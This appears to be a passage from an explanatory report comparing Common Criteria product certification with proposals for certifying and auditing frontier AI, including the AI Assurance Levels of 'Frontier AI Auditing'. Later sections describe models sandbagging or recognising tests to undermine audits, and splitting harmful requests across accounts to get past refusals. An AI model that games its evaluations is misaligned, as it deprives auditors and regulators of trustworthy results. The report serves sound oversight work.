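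In 2006, GAO asked for data on whether evaluation worked. The closest thing to an answer came 17 years later from sec-certs, a project outside the certification schemes. Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database by vendor, name and version. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

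At least one known vulnerability turned up for 362 certificates, about 7% of the total. But the matching software could trace products for only 684 certificates, and more than half of those had a known vulnerability. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

The researchers then tested whether products certified under stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (number or severity always falls as requirements get stricter) through 0 (no relationship) to +1. The table shows selected results.

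| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Interface specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Management of product versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
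| Flaw remediation | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

Products with higher levels did not have noticeably fewer known vulnerabilities, but those they had tended to be less severe. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, which means that the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. Janovsky and colleagues call this link strong, which somewhat overstates it. Flaw remediation, a common reason for the plus sign in "EAL4+", was not associated with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, possibly because vendors with good procedures for receiving reports of flaws also publish more flaws.

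The lack of a link between assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities is weaker evidence against certification than it looks. The calculation covered 2,927 certificates, far more than the software could match with the vulnerability database, so it probably counted many products as free of vulnerabilities only because they had no match. The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on how closely researchers examine a product, and they examine a popular operating system at EAL4 far more closely than an obscure device at EAL2.

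The analysis also leaves out smart cards, the products with the most thorough evaluations. Their manufacturers seldom report flaws to the public database, and the researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the category, one of them ROCA. The link with severity could also have other causes, since simpler products may be both easier to certify at a high level and less likely to have catastrophic bugs. Janovsky and colleagues compared certified products only with one another, so they could not determine whether certification made any of them safer.

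## What have AI certification proposals taken from the Common Criteria, and does it fit?

There is little evidence that certification made IT products safer, but the ISO working group responsible for the Common Criteria is already adapting the standard to AI. European law may also allow a Common Criteria certificate to count towards compliance with part of the EU's AI Act. And a group of AI researchers has proposed grading audits of AI companies by how much confidence they give, much as the evaluation assurance levels grade evaluations of products.

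### Extending the standard to AI

In April 2024, the working group began a preliminary study of how to evaluate AI. The study has led to two standards projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026).

ISO/IEC 26160 would keep the existing assurance requirements and add notes on applying them, and the individual steps of the evaluation methodology, to AI. It may also add a new class of functional requirements. A vendor could then claim that its model resists poisoned training data using standard wording from a catalogue, as a router vendor does for administrator logins. The working group has prepared a draft, but the project is at an early stage. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists it at stage 20.00, meaning ISO has registered it as a new project.

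ISO/IEC 25959 is narrower and slightly further along. It defines an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, as used in face recognition, video surveillance and self-driving cars. At a passport gate, for example, an evaluator might score the effort of designing glasses that make the system mistake the wearer for somebody else. It was a working draft in March 2026, and by June ISO listed it at stage 20.60, when comments are circulated. Other fields may use the table too, but it would probably help less with a chatbot, because it is harder to agree on what counts as a successful attack on one.

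The working group is also studying whether AI fits the concept of a target of evaluation. The concept is based on an IT product on the customer's premises, which describes a face recognition camera quite well but not a model that runs in its developer's data centre. One option is to redefine the term, and the study's outcome will affect the next revision of the Common Criteria. In March 2026 the group extended the study by six months, so it is drafting requirements for AI before it has settled which AI systems they can apply to.

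*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, a presentation on the ICCC programme in Rome for 1 October 2026, describes a modular protection profile intended for any system based on machine learning. The presenters say that evaluators of AI security usually concentrate on exploiting the model itself. They propose ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing instead, aimed at the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard, prEN 18282. These presumably include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. So far the profile is the presenters' own proposal, not a collaborative profile.

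### Can a certificate count under the EU's AI Act?

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it holds a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, is one of these, so in principle an EUCC certificate would qualify.

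The presumption has two conditions. First, the scheme's reference must have been published in the EU's Official Journal, and the Act does not specify whether publication of the EUCC's own regulation there is enough. Second, and probably more important in practice, the presumption applies only as far as the certificate covers the requirements. Article 15 requires protection against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. An EUCC certificate for the operating system underneath the model would cover neither. The vendor would need a security target with claims about the model, and no established profile yet supplies them.

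ENISA described a related difficulty when it examined the draft Act. Standards bodies seemed concerned that too little was known about how to apply existing security techniques to AI, and they were responding with ad hoc guidance and standards. ISO/IEC 26160 may fill part of the gap.

Even a suitable certificate would cover only cybersecurity, so the vendor would still have to meet the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 42 applies to high-risk systems but not to the separate cybersecurity duties of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, so this route is more useful to the maker of a passport gate than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

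### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the safety and security claims of companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the state of the art. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outsider can place in the audit's conclusions.

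The levels differ mainly in what the auditor may see. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights. The costs in the table are very rough estimates, and the last column shows what the researchers expected in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness |
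|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus their written reasoning; safety filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
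| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any system, process or decision; internal safety communications | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above; tamper-evident logs; hardware; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

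At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value, and the audit cannot detect abilities that take skill to draw out, systems the company has not mentioned, or deliberate concealment. In October 2025, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at this level.

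An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks can expose negligence, cherry-picked results, weak basic security and policies that nobody follows. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

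AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. Auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and can detect most concealment and corner-cutting. They can also find large undisclosed training runs if the records of computing use are good enough. They could still miss tampering in the hardware supply chain, or deception by a company that had compromised the monitoring equipment or colluded with others. From this level up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

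At AAL-4, the auditors assume that the company will use every opportunity to cheat. Several teams work independently, inspectors arrive unannounced, technicians take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn bounties. The auditors aim to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without safeguards. They still could not detect evasion that relies on wholly new techniques or on unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. The researchers think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

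For now they recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

#### Did the levels come from the Common Criteria?

The paper's AALs probably don't come from the Common Criteria, which does not appear in its list of more than 300 references. It cites the distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance in auditing, the use of reasonable assurance in aviation and nuclear power, and, for AAL-4, the verification of arms control treaties. A footnote lists two other uses of the levels' name or abbreviation, but neither is the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels. The closest connection is a citation of a 1998 computer security conference paper on measuring assurance.

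The projects that do explicitly build on the Common Criteria have borrowed other parts of it. ISO/IEC 26160 takes the assurance requirements and methodology, ISO/IEC 25959 takes the scoring of attacks, and the Rome proposal takes the protection profile. None of them sets out new levels for AI.

The two sets of levels also involve different adversaries. A product with a higher EAL has generally had to withstand a more capable outside attacker, while an auditor working to a higher AAL has to allow for a more dishonest company.

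### Confidence and danger are different scales

EALs and AALs both grade how thorough an evaluation was, while other well-known tiers in AI grade how dangerous a system is or how strong its safeguards must be. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones heavily and leaves most others alone. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023 to match stricter safeguards to more dangerous models.

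A model can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, it might be dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards while its developer has had only a three-week audit at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could also conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. This cannot happen with an EAL certificate, because a product that fails evaluation does not get one. A government that required only AAL-3 would therefore learn a great deal about its suppliers but would not rule out dangerous ones. To do that, it would also need to specify what the audit must find.

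The scales are still related, since a more dangerous system justifies a more expensive check. Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing a level on this basis.

### Can an evaluation keep up with the model?

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one configuration of a product. For an AI system, that configuration includes the developer's hidden instructions to the model, the input and output filters, the memory, the tools the system can use, and the rules that decide which model receives a question. A developer can change any of these without changing the model. If an auditor tests a chatbot without web access and the company turns web access on a week later, the audit no longer covers the system people are using.

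Evaluators already have this problem during testing. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models halfway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, and that some providers substitute weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded.

Their answer is to attach conditions to each conclusion and downgrade it automatically when the conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they occur, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. This would be much better than certificate maintenance, which starts with the vendor's own account of what it changed.

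Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be before it requires a new audit. The monitoring tools are also immature. Some techniques may detect altered weights from outside, but there is little research on whether they would reveal a change to a model's hidden instructions or filters, which are among the easiest things for a developer to change.

### What would the laboratory test against?

The laboratory that evaluated Juniper's routers could check whether an idle session ended after the set time, but no comparable specification of safe behaviour exists for a general-purpose model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing such systems.

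They would have auditors compare a company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Best practice matters because a company can make its promises easy to keep. For example, verifying a company's claim that it thought about safety before a release achieves little. Common Criteria vendors can do much the same with a narrow security target, and protection profiles were the remedy. An AI profile limited to cybersecurity, like the one on the programme in Rome, is a realistic start because theft of a model's weights is easier to define than harmful advice, but such a profile would leave most questions about the model's behaviour unanswered.

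The American remedy for inconsistent laboratories, publishing the exact tests, would also work less well for AI models than for products such as routers, because a developer can train a model on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest including marked data in the tests so that auditors can later check whether a model has trained on them. But secret tests are harder for outsiders to compare, so AI certification would lose some of the comparability that the United States gained from its profiles.

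### What if the model recognises the test?

The Common Criteria assumes that attackers are outside the product and has no provision for a product that works against its own evaluation. An AI model might do this by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing badly so that testers underestimate it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check for sandbagging from AAL-2 upwards, using access to the model's internal workings. They also want tests that resemble real use and that the company cannot observe. These measures make a test harder to recognise or a false result easier to spot, but they do not guarantee that the model will behave the same way once customers have it. In January 2026 the researchers thought it would be at least a few months before models could plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Eleven months have passed since then, so auditors can no longer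 rely much on that estimate.

This is probably the most serious mismatch. Faster re-evaluation can handle changing models and committees can write specifications, but both depend on test results that reflect how the model normally behaves.

### Is the product the right thing to certify?

At EAL3 and above, a laboratory examines the site where the vendor develops the product, but only as it affects the product. With AI, some of the largest risks may lie elsewhere in the company. An audit of a well-protected chatbot would miss a more capable model that only employees use. It would also miss poor security around the stored weights, which could let a thief copy them and run the model without any of the chatbot's safeguards.

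Adding up evaluations of single products would not solve this. Common Criteria laboratories can build on a chip's certificate when they evaluate an application that runs on it, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the safety of an AI system often can't be inferred from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with it if the request is split into innocent parts and sent from several accounts. Good controls can also keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying.

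They therefore make the company the main unit of audit, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This suits the risks better, but it is expensive and needs expertise that few auditors have. They estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Company audits would also be harder to compare than evaluations of six routers under one profile.

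### How much should outsiders see?

Common Criteria laboratories keep their detailed evidence confidential, but a buyer can read the security target to see what the vendor claimed. Outsiders usually learn less about an AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that such evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts, and that published accounts often omit the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name.

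They suggest a compromise in which the board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report, while the public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. If the summary also named the model version and safety settings on which the conclusion depends, it would give readers much of what a security target does. METR did something similar in 2025, when it read an unredacted Anthropic report and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, so it matters who is allowed to do the audit.

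### Should evaluators need a licence?

Common Criteria laboratories need accreditation, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar programme for AI auditors, with extra credentials for specialities such as biosecurity. Accreditation could keep out unqualified auditors, and the threat of losing it could discourage lax auditing.

A strict requirement now could also leave companies waiting for an auditor, because so few people are qualified, and a regulator might write today's immature methods into licence conditions. As a middle position, the researchers would let a single organisation or small team carry out an AAL-1 audit under lighter independence rules, but would require accreditation from AAL-2 upward. Individuals without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The researchers also want an oversight body, modelled on the one for American financial auditors, that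 could inspect audits and revoke accreditation.

The Ingenico case is a better argument for the oversight body than for accreditation, because the laboratory that passed the card terminal already had a licence.
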